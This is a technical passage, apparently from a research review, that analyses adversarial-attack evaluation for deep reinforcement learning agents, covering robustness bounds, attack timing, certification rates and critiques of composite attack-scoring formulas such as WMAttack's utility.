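Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this form in 2010 for a policy that learns by imitating an expert. If the imitator errs at a fraction $e$ of the steps in the expert's episodes, each $T$ steps long, it does worse than the expert by at most $T^2e$. For an attack, the clean policy corresponds to the expert, and $e$ is the flip rate measured on clean episodes. The bound holds because the chance of any flip in an episode is at most $Te$, and after the first flip the victim can lose at most $T$ points.

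With 1,000 steps and a flip rate of 0.1%, the bound is 1,000 points, the entire possible return. A loss that large is plausible for a robot that can fall over, since one bad action at the start may be enough to cause it. If the clean policy can always recover from a single flip after losing at most 5 points, the reward drop is at most $1{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 5 = 5$, with the flip rate now measured under attack. Whether the damage grows with the length of the episode or with its square depends on whether the victim can recover.

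Zhang and colleagues, who developed SA-DQN, proved a bound of the same kind for discounted return. Their Theorem 5 covers the strongest possible attack within the budget:

$$\max_s \left[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\right] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}.$$

Here $\tilde V$ is the value under attack, $\hat s$ is any observation the attacker may show in place of $s$, TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of a single reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, $(1-\gamma)^2$ is 0.0001, so

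$$\alpha = 2\,(1 + 9{,}900)\,R_{\max} = 19{,}802\,R_{\max}.$$

The flip equation directly gives a similar constant. At this discount factor, every Q-value lies between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$. If the action probabilities move by a distance $d$, the expected Q-value can fall by at most $200R_{\max}d$ at each step. The discounted weights across all steps add up to 100, so the total drop is at most $20{,}000R_{\max}d$.

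No attack can do that much damage, because the discounted return lies between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$ and so can fall by at most $200R_{\max}$. The theorem is therefore informative only when the distance is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. This threshold shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1.

| Discount factor | Constant (× largest reward) | Largest possible loss (× largest reward) | Distance above which the bound is uninformative |
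|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 182 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 200 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 1,998,002 | 2,000 | 0.0010 |

If rewards are never negative, the largest possible loss and the threshold are both halved. For a DQN, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if the attacker can flip the action in even one state. For a robot policy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to moving the average command by only about $0.025\sigma$.

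The theorem is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues use it to justify penalising changes in the action probabilities, and policies trained with that penalty held up better under attack. But a small distance doesn't make a policy good. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random has no skill, but its distance is zero everywhere, so it is guaranteed to lose no reward under attack.

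*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) uses the same constant, $\alpha$, to bound the lost value in terms of the network's weights. Multiplying together a measure of the size of each layer's weights gives $L$, which bounds how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. The lost value is then at most $\alpha c L \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the attack budget and $c$ depends on the type of policy (1/4 for a policy that chooses from a list of actions). Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, which can't increase $L$ or the bound.

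The paper's title is stronger than this result supports. Lowering the upper bound on the loss doesn't guarantee a lower loss, and the bound is often too high to be useful. At a discount factor of 0.99, a Gaussian policy with $\sigma = 1$ needs $L\epsilon$ below about 0.025 for the bound to be informative. At a budget of 0.075, $L$ would have to be below 0.34, meaning that the network shrinks every change in its input to about a third of its size or less. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. Their experiments on three simulated robots are better evidence for pruning than the theorem. They report that moderate pruning often improved robustness without hurting clean performance.

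They also give a version that replaces the largest distance with the average over the states the clean policy visits. The constant stays the same, but the average can be far smaller than the largest distance. If an attacker can completely change the policy's choice in only one of every 1,000 visited states, the average distance is 0.001 and the bound is about $20R_{\max}$, a tenth of the largest possible loss. The bound based on the largest distance is $19{,}802R_{\max}$ for the same policy.

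### Choosing when to attack

If a flip loses more reward at some steps than at others, an attacker can save effort by perturbing only the steps where it loses the most. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to test this. Its attack perturbs only the steps where the victim strongly prefers one action, measured by the gap in probability between its most and least preferred actions. For a DQN, these probabilities are computed from the Q-values. The perturbation pushes the victim towards its least preferred action.

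Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C policies on Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They varied the threshold for the gap to find the lowest share of attacked steps that reduced the reward as much as attacking every step did. The 25% figure is the average of those shares. If the perturbations succeeded equally often in both attacks, each flip in the timed attack removed four times as much reward, on average, as a flip in the attack on every step. Some of this difference may come from a floor effect, since an attack on every step can't push the score below the game's minimum however many actions it changes.

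The gap between two actions' probabilities is only a rough guide to how much reward a flip loses. A policy can give an action a probability of 0.99 even when the alternative is only slightly worse, because training keeps raising the probability of whichever action earns more.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared two attacks on an A3C Pong player that used nearly the same number of perturbations, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. One attack perturbed every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, and did little damage. The other perturbed a frame only when the victim's estimate of its future reward exceeded 1.4, about 120 times per episode, and was very effective. A high estimate is a prediction that the victim will score soon. This is not quite the same as a prediction that a flipped action would lose a lot of reward, but in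 Pong the two probably coincide often.

Later results are more mixed. On four Breakout policies, He and colleagues compared a strategically timed attack with FGSM, a simple one-step attack that they applied at every time step. Lower returns mean a stronger attack.

| Return in Breakout | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 356 | 385 | 416 | 427 |
| White-box, every step | 34 | 35 | 35 | 41 |
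| White-box, timed | 58 | 55 | 58 | 44 |
| Black-box, every step | 118 | 120 | 128 | 130 |
| Black-box, timed | 68 | 68 | 70 | 69 |

With full access to the victim, the timed attack achieved 93% to 99% of the other attack's reward drop. He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of finding the critical states. When the attacker had to practise on a substitute policy, the timed attack did clearly more damage than the other attack. Timing alone probably doesn't explain this, because changing fewer steps can increase the damage only if the other attack's extra flips were improving the victim's play. The attacks may also differ in how they compute each perturbation, and one-step perturbations often transfer poorly from one policy to another.

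The strongest attack on most of the Breakout policies was He and colleagues' own method, which learns a sequence of perturbations from past attacks and their effect on future reward. It left the four policies with 6 to 8 points in the white-box tests. In a football simulation, the simpler attacks often made the player lose control of the ball, while the learned attack tended to make him pass to an opponent. Both change the player's action, but a pass to an opponent loses more reward, so the damage depends on which action the attack causes as well as when it causes it.

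*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) gives an example where waiting for the right moment doesn't help. The attacks jam a control system for short periods instead of altering observations. The paper compares a learned attacker that can choose when to jam with a simple one that starts at once and keeps going.

| Time steps of jamming needed to crash 95% of episodes | Pendulum | CartPole | Quadrotor |
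|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once, one block | 30 | 30 | more than 80 |
| Learned schedule | 34 | 35 | 31 |

In the two balancing tasks, the learned attacker also started at once and jammed in a single block, so it had no advantage. A balancing pole is always close to falling, so no moment is much better than another to attack. With the quadrotor, a small flying robot, the learned attacker often split its jamming into separate blocks and needed less than half the time. It still started almost immediately, so the gain came from the jamming pattern, not from waiting for a vulnerable state.

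The ARB4WM benchmark of Zhang and colleagues includes attacks that cover only part of an episode. One covers the first half, to show whether the victim recovers once its observations are clean again. Another covers the second half, when the victim has settled into a routine. The finding that early perturbations are especially harmful fits the flip equation, because an early mistake leaves more reward to lose. It also fits the idea that corrupted memory persists in these agents, and comparing total return can't separate the two explanations.

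### Certified actions and kept return

A high action certification rate limits the number of flips, but not how much reward each remaining flip loses. Oikarinen and colleagues reported both the certification rate and the return for three robustly trained Pong players. All three scored a perfect 21 without an attack.

| Pong player | Certification rate at 1/255 | Return at 1/255 | Return at 3/255 | Return at 5/255 |
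|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.894 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 0.755 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

The player with the best certification rate was the only one to collapse. It collapsed at a perturbation budget of 5/255, while its certificate covers only perturbations of up to 1/255, so the two results are consistent.

The table shows that a perfect certification rate at one budget is a poor predictor of performance at a larger one. All three players tied at 1/255, so the table is not evidence that a lower rate is better, or even harmless, at the same budget. A fairer test would compare certification rates with returns, both at 5/255. The returns also come from one kind of untargeted attack, so a stronger attack might still beat the two RADIAL players.

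A player can have a modest certification rate and still win every point, partly because of how it was trained. SA-DQN is trained to keep the top action fixed in every state. RADIAL-DQN's training multiplies the penalty for a possible flip by the difference between the two actions' Q-values, so the penalty is almost zero when those values are nearly equal. Oikarinen and colleagues designed it this way because taking a different but equally good action is not a problem. RADIAL-A3C uses differences in action probabilities instead of differences in Q-values. In terms of the flip equation, SA-DQN's training reduces $F$, while RADIAL's training is designed to reduce $F \times \bar c$.

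### Greedy worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted a measure that, unlike the certification rate, takes the consequences of flips into account. Their greedy worst-case reward works as follows:

1. At each step, compute the same lower and upper limits on every action's score that a certificate uses.
2. List every action that might come out on top, meaning that its upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit.
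3. Execute the listed action with the lowest clean score, which is the Q-value for a DQN or the action probability for A3C.
4. Add the reward, move to the next state and repeat until the episode ends.

The total estimates the return under the worst possible attack, and computing it takes only one pass through the episode. For a DQN with accurate Q-values, the procedure picks the available flip that loses the most reward at each step.

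The greedy choice can do less damage in the long run than another choice would. Q-values are calculated as if the clean policy takes over after the current step. Suppose one flip reduces the return by 1 point and creates no opportunity for further damage, while another reduces it by only 0.5 points but leads to a state where the next flip loses 10. The greedy method picks the first flip and misses the larger total loss.

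Checking every sequence of actions would avoid this, but the number of sequences grows exponentially. Two possible actions at each of 80 steps give about $10^{24}$ sequences. A quicker exact method exists for problems small enough to list all their states and allowed observations. Zhang and colleagues proved in the SA-DQN paper that an evaluator can start with any estimate of each state's value, repeatedly update it assuming the attacker shows the most damaging allowed observation, and reach the true worst case. Image-based games are far too large for this method.

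Oikarinen and colleagues tested the greedy method on a small task, in which a RADIAL-DQN player had to earn its first point within 80 frames of Freeway. They compared the results with an exhaustive search over the same lists of possible actions, using five attack budgets from 1.0/255 to 1.5/255. The two methods agreed in every episode at three of the budgets and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two. In the remaining three episodes, the greedy method overestimated the worst-case reward. The certification rate tracked the exhaustive result less closely.

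That is encouraging, but the test used one policy, one game and a yes-or-no outcome over a short period. The exhaustive search also doesn't give the exact worst case for a real attacker, since the lists can include actions that no allowed perturbation would produce. The greedy result can therefore be too high, because the method looks only one step ahead, or too low, because the limits are loose.

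The comparison between the greedy measure and an actual attack at 1/255 is still informative.

| Victim | Clean return | Return under attack | Greedy worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, RADIAL-A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, undefended A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Bank Heist, RADIAL-A3C | 1,036.5 | 975 | 851.5 |
| Road Runner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |

For the RADIAL-A3C Pong player, about a quarter of the decisions have no certificate, but taking the least preferred possible action at all of them lost no points. Its uncertified flips therefore seem to do little harm to its score. An untargeted attack barely affected the Road Runner player, but the worst possible actions would reduce its score to zero. Either a better attack could ruin this policy, or the limits are so loose that the list of possible actions includes some that no attacker could cause. The same two explanations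 apply to the undefended A3C player in Pong, although it did collapse under an actual attack at 5/255.

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the greedy measure is a better indicator of robust performance than the certification rate. They cite Freeway and Pong, where SA-DQN has the higher certification rate but, they say, RADIAL-DQN has the higher greedy reward. The published figures support this only weakly. In Pong the greedy rewards are equal, at 21.0. In Freeway SA-DQN gets 30.0 and RADIAL-DQN 33.25, but their clean returns are 30.0 and 33.2, so neither agent lost any reward and RADIAL-DQN was better to begin with.

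### Flips and drops in the WMAttack results

Guo and colleagues' per-task results show that action flips and lost reward can be only loosely related across tasks. In Pong, the selected attack changed 32.2% of the actions and caused a normalised reward drop of 1.971, close to the worst possible. In walker stand, where a simulated two-legged robot must stay upright, the selected attack changed 91.9% of the actions but caused a drop of only 0.149.

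The two scales aren't directly comparable, because $D$ can reach about 2 in Pong. Acrobot, which is in the same control suite as walker stand, gives a cleaner comparison. Its flip rate was 0.328 and its drop was 0.986. Episodes in the suite all have the same length, so $D/F$ is roughly proportional to the share of the clean return that an average flip destroys. By that measure, an average flip destroyed about 18 times as large a share in acrobot as in walker stand. This is plausible, since a standing robot can stay upright despite many wrong motor commands, while acrobot has to swing up and balance with a single motor.

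The flip rates did not predict which tasks had the largest reward drops. Across the 20 control tasks, the correlation between $F$ and $D$ is about −0.15, calculated from the published per-task figures. It changes to −0.46 without pendulum swingup, where the victim probably had no reward to lose. Across the Atari games, excluding Freeway, Pong and Private Eye, which have unusual values of $D$, the correlation is about 0.1.

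These data don't establish that more flips lead to less damage. With only 20 tasks, a correlation of −0.15 could easily be due to chance, and removing one task shifts it to −0.46. The tasks also differ in their victims, in how much reward each flip loses, and in the number of motor commands, which affects $F$ because the threshold for counting a flip is fixed. Each task contributes only the attack that scored best overall, so the data don't show what happens when the flip rate changes within a task.

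Within the same tasks, however, reward drop and flip rate often rose together. Guo and colleagues ran their search on 26 Atari games with four attack families, which makes 104 pairs of game and family. They ran it once from random configurations and once from configurations that had worked on similar tasks. Starting from the latter led to a larger final reward drop in 85 pairs and a higher flip rate in 92, so both measures must have risen in at least 73 pairs.

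The pattern is strongest for three of the four families, each of which had a larger reward drop in 25 of 26 games. The exception is probably Freeway, where no attack lowered the return. FAB was less consistent, as its reward drop increased in 10 games and its flip rate in 16. With the better starting point, the average reward drop and average flip rate also rise together across families.

| Attack family | Mean flip rate | Mean reward drop |
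|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.251 | 0.331 |
| APGD-DLR | 0.606 | 0.714 |
| APGD-CE | 0.650 | 0.795 |
| PhysCond-WMA | 0.764 | 0.819 |

If the average reward lost per flip stays roughly constant within a game, the flip equation predicts that a stronger attack of the same general kind, which causes more flips, also does more damage. The flip rate is therefore a reasonable guide to damage when comparing similar attacks on one victim, but a poor one when comparing victims or tasks.

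Flip rate and reward drop can rank attacks differently even on the same games. A version of the search without either of WMAttack's two main components had the highest mean flip rate, 0.602, but a mean reward drop of 0.615. The full method had a lower flip rate, 0.568, and a larger drop, 0.665. The full method may have found flips that reduced reward more. But the difference in drop adds up to only about 5.2 over the 104 pairs, and a change in the Private Eye results alone could produce that.

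## Combining damage and cost in one attack score

Reward drop and flip rate can rank the same attacks differently, and neither includes an attack's cost. A program that searches through many attacks needs one number to rank them by, so several researchers have built scores that add measures of damage and subtract measures of cost. Such a score depends partly on choices unrelated to the victim, such as the weights and the unit of time.

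### The WMAttack formula

For each attack configuration, Guo and colleagues calculate a scalarised attack utility,

$$U = D + 0.25F - 0.15\log(1+T) - 0.05V .$$

$D$ is the normalised reward drop and $F$ is the action flip rate. $T$ is the time it takes to evaluate the configuration, including the time spent playing the test episodes. $V$ is the spread of the attacked returns, on the same scale as $D$:

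$$V = \frac{\text{standard deviation of attacked returns}}{|J_0| + 1}.$$

The first term measures damage, and the second gives credit for changing the victim's actions, whether or not the reward falls. The third steers the search away from slow attacks. Because of the logarithm, the penalty for going from 10 to 20 minutes is about the same as for going from 10 to 20 seconds. The last term penalises attacks whose results vary a lot from one episode to the next.

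Guo and colleagues built the score to guide their search program, which ranks candidates by $U$ to decide which ones to retest and imitate. The search uses only the order of the scores, so adding 100 to every $U$ would not affect it.

The weights set exchange rates between the terms. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they chose them or report results for other weights.

| Change in the attack | Effect on $U$ |
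|---|---|
| It flips every action instead of none | +0.25 |
| Its evaluation takes twice as long | −0.10 |
| Its evaluation takes ten times as long | −0.35 |
| $V$ rises by 1 | −0.05 |

When the victim has a large positive clean return, an attack that runs ten times as long gets a better score only if it removes about another 35% of that return. Halving the running time improves the score as much as flipping another 40% of the actions.

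The variability term usually has almost no effect. If every attacked return lies between zero and the clean return, the standard deviation can't exceed half the clean return, so $V$ is at most about 0.5 and the penalty at most about 0.025. For the earlier victim that always scores 20, an attack that halves every score has a $V$ of 0, and one that leaves half the games alone and reduces the rest to zero has a $V$ of 0.48. The two attacks have the same $D$, and their $U$ differs by only 0.024. It is also debatable whether variability should lower the score rather than raise it. An attacker who wants dependable results would prefer the first attack, but someone assessing the safety of a robot may worry more about the second.

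### Seconds, minutes and the sign of U

Guo and colleagues do not give the unit of $T$ or the running time of individual configurations. Both can be estimated by working backwards from their published $D$, $F$ and $U$. The times and converted scores below are such estimates, not figures from their paper.

In the game Alien, the selected attack has a $D$ of 0.671, an $F$ of 0.684 and a $U$ of 0.195. The first two terms add up to $0.671 + 0.25 \times 0.684 = 0.842$, so the penalties must total 0.647. If $V$ is close to zero and the logarithm is natural,

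$$\log(1+T) = \frac{0.647}{0.15} \approx 4.31, \qquad T \approx e^{4.31} - 1 \approx 74 .$$

The unit is almost certainly seconds. The whole search took an average of 106 minutes per Atari game, and a single run of 74 minutes would have used most of that time. A $V$ of 0.5 would shorten the estimate to 62 seconds.

If the program had measured the same run in minutes, $T$ would be 1.23 and $U$ would be about 0.72. The next table repeats the calculation for other units. Its last column uses the average results for IRIS, a slower world-model agent that Guo and colleagues attacked on ten Atari games. The means for IRIS were 0.550 for $D$, 0.474 for $F$ and −0.214 for $U$, which correspond to a typical run of about six minutes.

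| Unit of $T$ | $U$ for Alien | Mean $U$ for IRIS (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | −0.84 | −1.25 |
| Seconds | 0.195 | −0.214 |
| Minutes | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Hours | 0.84 | 0.65 |

When every run lasts much longer than one unit of time, changing the unit shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the shift can change a score's sign, which Guo and colleagues interpret. On Atari, WMAttack has a mean utility of 0.430, the Claudini-style baseline −0.132 and random search −0.163. They write that WMAttack's positive score indicates that the strength of its attacks "justifies the search cost". If they had measured time in minutes, all three methods would have had positive scores, of roughly 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4.

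Another problem with this interpretation is that $T$ is the time needed to evaluate one configuration, but the search evaluates many. If $T$ is instead the average search time of 106 minutes, converted to seconds, the mean utility is about −0.12. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so the negative value doesn't show that the search was a waste of time. Whether finding a serious weakness is worth 106 minutes of computing depends on what the computing costs and what the policy controls.

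The score also depends on the speed of the computer. A machine twice as fast adds about 0.10 to every $U$, and one about four times as fast would raise the IRIS average to zero with the same attacks. On Atari, the older agent DreamerV2 lost slightly less reward than IRIS (0.539 against 0.550), yet its mean $U$ was 0.19 higher. Nearly all of that gap comes from running time, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Treating $U$ as a measure of vulnerability would therefore make IRIS look more robust than DreamerV2, mainly because IRIS is slower to run.

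The sign also affects another of the paper's measures. Guo and colleagues count how often a search reaches 90% of its final best utility, and report a rate of zero for IRIS because its final utilities are negative. If the best utility is −0.214, 90% of it is −0.193, which is higher than the best, so the search can't reach the target however quickly it finds its best attack. A fairer target would be a fixed distance below the best utility, such as 0.05, because it wouldn't depend on where zero lies.

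Evaluation time also depends on how many episodes the evaluator plays and how long they last. Retesting a configuration over twice as many episodes lowers its $U$ by about 0.10, even if the attack is just as strong. An attack that ends the game early takes less time to evaluate, so it scores slightly higher even if it computes its perturbations no more efficiently.

### When the strongest attack loses

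Guo and colleagues select the configuration with the highest $U$ for each task, but they also list the best one from each attack family, so readers can check whether the selected attack did the most damage. Another family's listed configuration had a larger $D$ in 13 of the 26 Atari games and 7 of the 20 control tasks.

| Task | Selected attack: $D$ ($U$) | Most damaging listed attack: $D$ ($U$) |
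|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.671 (0.195) | 0.722 (−0.101) |
| Hero | 0.643 (0.229) | 0.772 (0.157) |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.697 (0.193) | 0.837 (0.170) |
| Up'n Down | 0.709 (0.196) | 0.890 (0.084) |
| Quadruped run | 0.643 (0.307) | 0.925 (0.228) |

These counts are minimums because the table shows only the configuration with the highest $U$ in each family, leaving out any that did more damage but had a lower $U$. In 11 of the 13 Atari games, the more damaging attack was PhysCond-WMA, which targets weaknesses of world models. It tends to be slow. In Alien, its run must have taken between about 4 and 21 minutes, depending on its flip rate, compared with about 74 seconds for the selected attack.

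When search time is limited, it makes sense to pass over the slower attack. In the time it takes to evaluate one slow configuration, the program could try several fast ones, one of which might be stronger. Preferring the fast attack is also reasonable when an evaluator has to repeat the test on many policies.

Lowering an attack's score because it takes longer makes no sense for a claim about the worst an attacker could do. An attack that removes 93% of the quadruped's reward is more damaging than one that removes 64%, even if it takes longer to evaluate. Real attackers do face time limits, since each perturbation has to be ready before the victim's next observation. But $T$ is the total time for the test in a simulator, which can wait for the attacker, so it doesn't measure the delay before each perturbation is ready.

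Choosing by $D$ instead would raise WMAttack's mean drop from 1.034 to about 1.07 on Atari and from 0.682 to about 0.71 on the control tasks. These changes in the averages are small, but the effect on single tasks can be large. Choosing by $D$ would also reverse WMAttack's narrow loss in Breakout, where its selected attack has a $D$ of 0.879 and the baselines reached 0.927 and 0.906. PhysCond-WMA reached 0.933 there. However, the comparison would not be quite fair, because the baselines may also have produced more damaging attacks that were not selected.

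### Half the utility from one game

Because $D$ has no upper limit in games with negative scores, a single game can dominate the average of $U$ as well. With time measured in seconds, WMAttack's $U$ values on the 26 Atari games add up to 11.19, and Private Eye accounts for 5.98 of that, or about 53%. Without that game, the mean falls from 0.430 to 0.21. The median across all 26 games is also 0.21, and $U$ is positive in 22 of them.

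Excluding Private Eye also reverses the order of the two baselines. The Claudini-style search has the higher mean utility when the game is included, at −0.132 against −0.163 for random search, but random search is slightly ahead without it, at −0.19 against −0.20. The latter difference is too small to favour either method, but the reversal shows that the original order was weak evidence for ranking them.

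Private Eye is also the one game in which the variability term clearly matters. The selected attack has a $D$ of 7.146, an $F$ of 0.702 and a $U$ of 5.984, so its penalties total 1.34. If running time accounted for all of that, the run would have taken about two hours, longer than the average search for a whole game. If the run took three minutes instead, $V$ would be about 11, meaning that the standard deviation of the attacked returns would be about 11 times the clean return and larger than the average drop. With a weight of 0.05, the penalty for this variability would be only 0.56, which would do little to steer a search away from a configuration whose huge average drop comes from a few extreme episodes.

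### Whether flips deserve their own term

One argument against including $F$ is that $D$ already includes every flip that loses reward, by the flip equation. Adding $F$ counts those flips twice and gives the same credit to flips that do no harm. In Freeway, the selected attack gains 0.13 of utility for changing half of the victim's actions, although the victim lost no reward. The extra term can also reverse a ranking. Before costs, an attack with a $D$ of 0.50 and a flip rate of 20% has a utility of 0.55, while an equally costly attack with a $D$ of 0.40 and a flip rate of 80% has a utility of 0.60.

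However, a search can learn from flips before it has found any attack that lowers the reward. Suppose the first ten configurations all leave a Pong player's score at 21, but one changes 15% of the actions and the others change 1%. That one is the obvious place to look further. The flip rate also averages over every decision in an episode, often hundreds or thousands, while each episode gives only one return. And flips may reveal changes in behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, such as speeding.

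The results in *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) help show how much a measure of changed actions adds. The paper tests its own attack and five earlier ones on DreamerV3 in walker walk, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk. All six attacks could change each pixel by at most 24/255. The paper reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and attacked action probabilities instead of a flip rate. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

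| Attack on walker walk | Reward drop | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 1.84% | 0.753 |
| Illusory | 16.50% | 1.018 |
| PA-AD | 17.38% | 1.350 |
| DAPGD | 18.79% | 0.775 |
| UAP-RL | 23.25% | 1.000 |
| CIVA | 26.07% | 1.130 |

PA-AD changed the robot's choices most but ranked fourth by damage. The contrast is sharper for a variant of CIVA. The full attack lowers the victim's estimate of its long-term reward, while the variant lowers its prediction of the immediate reward. The variant's KL divergence was 1.054, close to that of the full attack, but its reward drop was only 4.84%. Each figure is an average over just five episodes, so small differences mean little, but a gap this large is less likely to be due to chance.

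In Pong, the two measures agreed much more closely. CIVA, MAD and Illusory caused the three largest drops in reward and the three largest changes in the action probabilities, in the same order.

So a measure of changed actions adds information, but not always about damage. This supports using $F$ to decide which configurations to try next, but leaving it out of the score used to pick the final attack. If an evaluator cares about flips for another reason, such as safety, reporting the flip rate in its own column is clearer.

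### Scoring stealth by the share of steps attacked

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a score with a different kind of cost. They trained an attacker that decides at each step whether to perturb the observation, and wanted it to do a lot of damage with few perturbations. Their score is

$$r = \alpha\,(\text{success rate} - \text{share of steps attacked}) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{R_u - R}{R_u - R_l},$$

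with $\alpha = 0.5$. The success rate is the share of perturbations that change the victim's action. $R$ is the attacked return, and $R_u$ and $R_l$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. The first part measures stealth and the second measures damage. Unlike running time, the share of steps attacked doesn't depend on the computer.

Li and colleagues illustrate the score with three attacks on a Pong player. They mention only the upper limit of 21, but a lower limit of −21 reproduces their figures. For the first attack, the stealth part is $1.00 - 0.56 = 0.44$, the damage part is $(21 + 9.38)/42 = 0.72$, and the average of the two is 0.58.

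| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps attacked | 56% | 15% | 4% |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Stealth part | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Attacked return | −9.38 | −8.69 | −11.44 |
| Damage part | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Score | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The first two attacks do almost the same damage, but the second perturbs about a quarter as many steps and scores clearly better. The ranking hardly depends on the weights. Case 3 is best on both parts of the score, so it ranks first for any $\alpha$, and case 2 beats case 1 unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.04. Anyone proposing a combined score could quickly find the weight at which a ranking changes.

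However, the printed formulas produce the scores in the table only if you ignore the floor brackets around each fraction. The text describes these brackets as keeping one decimal place, but rounding down to one decimal would give 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, a tie between the second and third attacks. Rounding down to a whole number, the usual meaning of the brackets, would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and put the best attack last.

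A more serious problem is that an attack can score well while doing almost nothing. In the same paper, the Pong player averages 17.91 points without an attack, which gives a damage part of 0.07. If an attacker perturbs one step in 1,000, changes the action there and causes no loss of points, the stealth part is 0.999 and the total is 0.54. That is nearly as high as the 0.58 for case 1, where the attack reduced the player's score by 27 points.

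This makes some of the paper's other results hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues tested attackers trained on one game in another, many of the scores were close to 0.5, which they took as a sign that the attacks still transferred to some extent. But attackers that rarely act and do little damage could also score near 0.5. Seeing the two parts of each score would distinguish these cases, but the paper reports only the total for the transfer results.

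The damage part also measures how far the player's final score is below the best possible score, not how much the attack reduced it. A player that loses 20–0 without an attack already has a damage part of 0.98. Replacing this part with the normalised impact, which measures the loss from the clean return, would fix this.

### Putting odds on detection

Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, combines damage with the chance that someone notices the attack. The victims use a reward machine, a small diagram of the stages of a task that tells the agent how far it has got. The machine relies on labels for events, such as "the agent has pressed the button", and the attacks hide real labels or add false ones. The thesis scores each attack by

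$$\text{impact score} = \frac{\alpha\sqrt{\text{failure rate}}}{\text{tampering rate} + \alpha}.$$

The failure rate is the share of episodes in which the victim fails its task, and the tampering rate is the share of label readings that the attacker changes. Nodari sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 by "arbitrarily assuming" that tampering with 20% of the readings gives a 50% chance of detection. An attack that always works but tampers with 20% of the readings should then be about as good as an undetectable one that works half the time. The formula scores these two attacks at 0.714 and 0.707, roughly as Nodari intended.

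Squaring the score makes the assumption easier to see:

$$(\text{impact score})^2 = \text{failure rate} \times \left(\frac{\alpha}{\text{tampering rate} + \alpha}\right)^2 .$$

If the second factor is the chance of escaping detection, the squared score is the chance that the attack succeeds undetected. However, the chance of escaping detection is assumed rather than measured with a real detector.

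The choice of best attack depends on the assumption. In one experiment, the victims had to press a button, find the cookie that then appeared in one of two rooms, and eat it. They failed 28% of the time when random false labels were added to 20% of the readings. The failure rate rose to 39% with false labels on 30% of the readings and to 55% with false labels on 50%. The next table shows the scores recalculated from these results under three assumptions.

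| $\alpha$ | Tampering rate that gives a 50% chance of detection | Best noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 50%, the highest tested |

Nodari states the assumption and publishes the failure rates beside the scores, so anyone with a better estimate of the detection odds can recalculate the scores. Readers can't recalculate $U$ for most of the WMAttack results, because the tables leave out $T$ and $V$.

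### Attacks that no weights can select

A weighted sum has a limitation that better weights can't fix. Suppose an evaluator has three attacks to choose from.

| Attack | Damage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.2 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heavy | 1.0 | 1.0 |

None of the three attacks is dominated, meaning that no other attack does at least as much damage at the same or lower cost, so all three lie on the Pareto front. With a weight of $w$ on cost, the scores are 0.2 for the light attack, $0.5 - 0.5w$ for the medium one and $1 - w$ for the heavy one. The medium attack beats the light one only if $w$ is below 0.6, and beats the heavy one only if $w$ is above 1. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects the medium attack, even though it is the best choice for an evaluator who limits cost to 0.6.

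On a graph of damage against cost, the medium attack lies below the straight line joining the other two, so the front bends inwards there (it is non-convex). The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that when a whole front bends inwards, a weighted sum can find only the two extremes. It therefore advises caution when the shape of the front is unknown. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) points out that the front can also have gaps in control problems.

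The WMAttack results include, for example, finger spin, a task in which a simulated finger has to keep an object spinning. Subtracting $U$ from $D$ in these results gives each attack's net penalty, which is the two penalties minus the credit for flips.

| Attack on finger spin | $D$ | Net cost |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 0.420 | 0.638 |
| APGD-DLR | 0.505 | 0.664 |
| FAB | 0.614 | 0.736 |
| Square Attack | 0.730 | 0.786 |
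| PhysCond-WMA | 0.882 | 0.786 |

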